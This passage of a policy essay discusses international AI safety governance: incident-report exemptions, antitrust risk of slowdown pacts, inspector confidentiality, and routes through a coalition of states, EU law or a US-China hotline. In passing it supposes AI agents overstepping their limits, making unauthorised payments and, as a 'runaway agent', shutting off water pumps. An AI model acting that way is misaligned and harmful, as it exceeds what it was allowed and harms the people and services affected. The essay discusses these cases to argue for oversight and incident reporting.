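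Obernolte and Trahan's draft would renew that law. But the exemption covers information about threats to computer security, and might not extend to information about an AI agent that made unauthorised payments without hacking anything. Congress could widen the exemption to cover AI incidents. Mandatory reports to an authority also avoid most of the problem, because the authority can remove commercial details before passing on the lesson.

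An agreement to slow down carries much more legal risk than an exchange of incident reports. If leading companies privately agreed to delay their next models, customers could reasonably complain that the companies had restricted supply. This is a good reason to make Amodei's fifth principle a law rather than a pact, since companies would then be obeying a statute instead of colluding with each other.

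Companies also fear that inspectors will leak secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access could reveal how a company trains its models, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself. Governments can have security failures too, as UK AISI's July tests showed. The fear is greater with foreign inspectors, some of whom might report to an intelligence service.

The draft addresses part of this problem by letting only CAISI staff with a specific need read incident reports, and by letting companies remove trade secrets from what they publish if they keep the original for five years. For foreign inspectors, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model in managed access, which lets a factory cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check for banned chemicals. An AI company could similarly let inspectors run tests on the company's computers without copying anything. Under Trager's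 design, no foreigner would need to enter the laboratory at all, because the international body would examine the national regulator instead.

None of this stops an evaluator from remembering a valuable idea and taking it to a competitor. Waiting periods between jobs, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors, would reduce that risk but also make the work less attractive to people who are already scarce.

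### Three routes to an international regime

Governments could act without waiting for the UN by forming a coalition of willing states, relying on companies to follow EU law everywhere, or building on a narrow arrangement between the United States and China.

| Route | What it needs | Whom it leaves out | What it could deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of willing states | A shared form, contact points and an agreement on confidentiality | At first, the United States and China, and so the home governments of most frontier developers | Exchange of incident reports, especially from users |
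| EU law followed abroad | An AI Office that enforces the law, and companies that want one standard | Governments outside the EU, which get no right to see reports; models never offered in the EU | The same safety tests for customers everywhere |
| US-China arrangement | Prompt reporting at home, and some way to check what the other side says | Every other country | Warnings that prevent a crisis |

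Norway, Finland and Singapore have started building the coalition. It can move quickly because members that already trust one another can begin without the rest. Its members could not force an American developer to explain why a model misbehaved, but they could require an explanation from any developer that wants to sell to their governments. Twenty countries acting together would have far more bargaining power than Kenya alone.

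The second route depends on the Brussels effect, legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies applying EU rules worldwide. They sometimes do this because the EU is too large a market to lose and making separate products for other markets would cost more. Bradford's theory suggests that testing rules will spread more easily than reporting rules. A developer that tests a model for the EU has tested the same model that it sells in Brazil, but it can report an incident to the AI Office without telling Brazil, at no extra cost. Companies can also keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its AI models because of regulatory uncertainty.

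California could have a similar influence, since many leading developers have their headquarters there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. A federal law that replaced SB 53 would end that influence, so the dispute in Washington over state laws matters to other countries too.

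The third route includes the two countries that develop the most advanced models. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline. At the summit, Xi Jinping asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese account describes no specific mechanism the leaders agreed on.

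Competition between the United States and China limits how far they can cooperate on AI safety. Amodei welcomes the incident channel and wants more cooperation with China on safety, but also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. These aims are compatible for a simple warning about a runaway agent, which requires the sender to give up little, but harder to reconcile for joint testing, because each side would learn how good the other's models are. A channel between Washington and Beijing would also not oblige anyone to warn other countries, for example to alert waterworks in Peru if an American agent stopped the pumps in Kenya.
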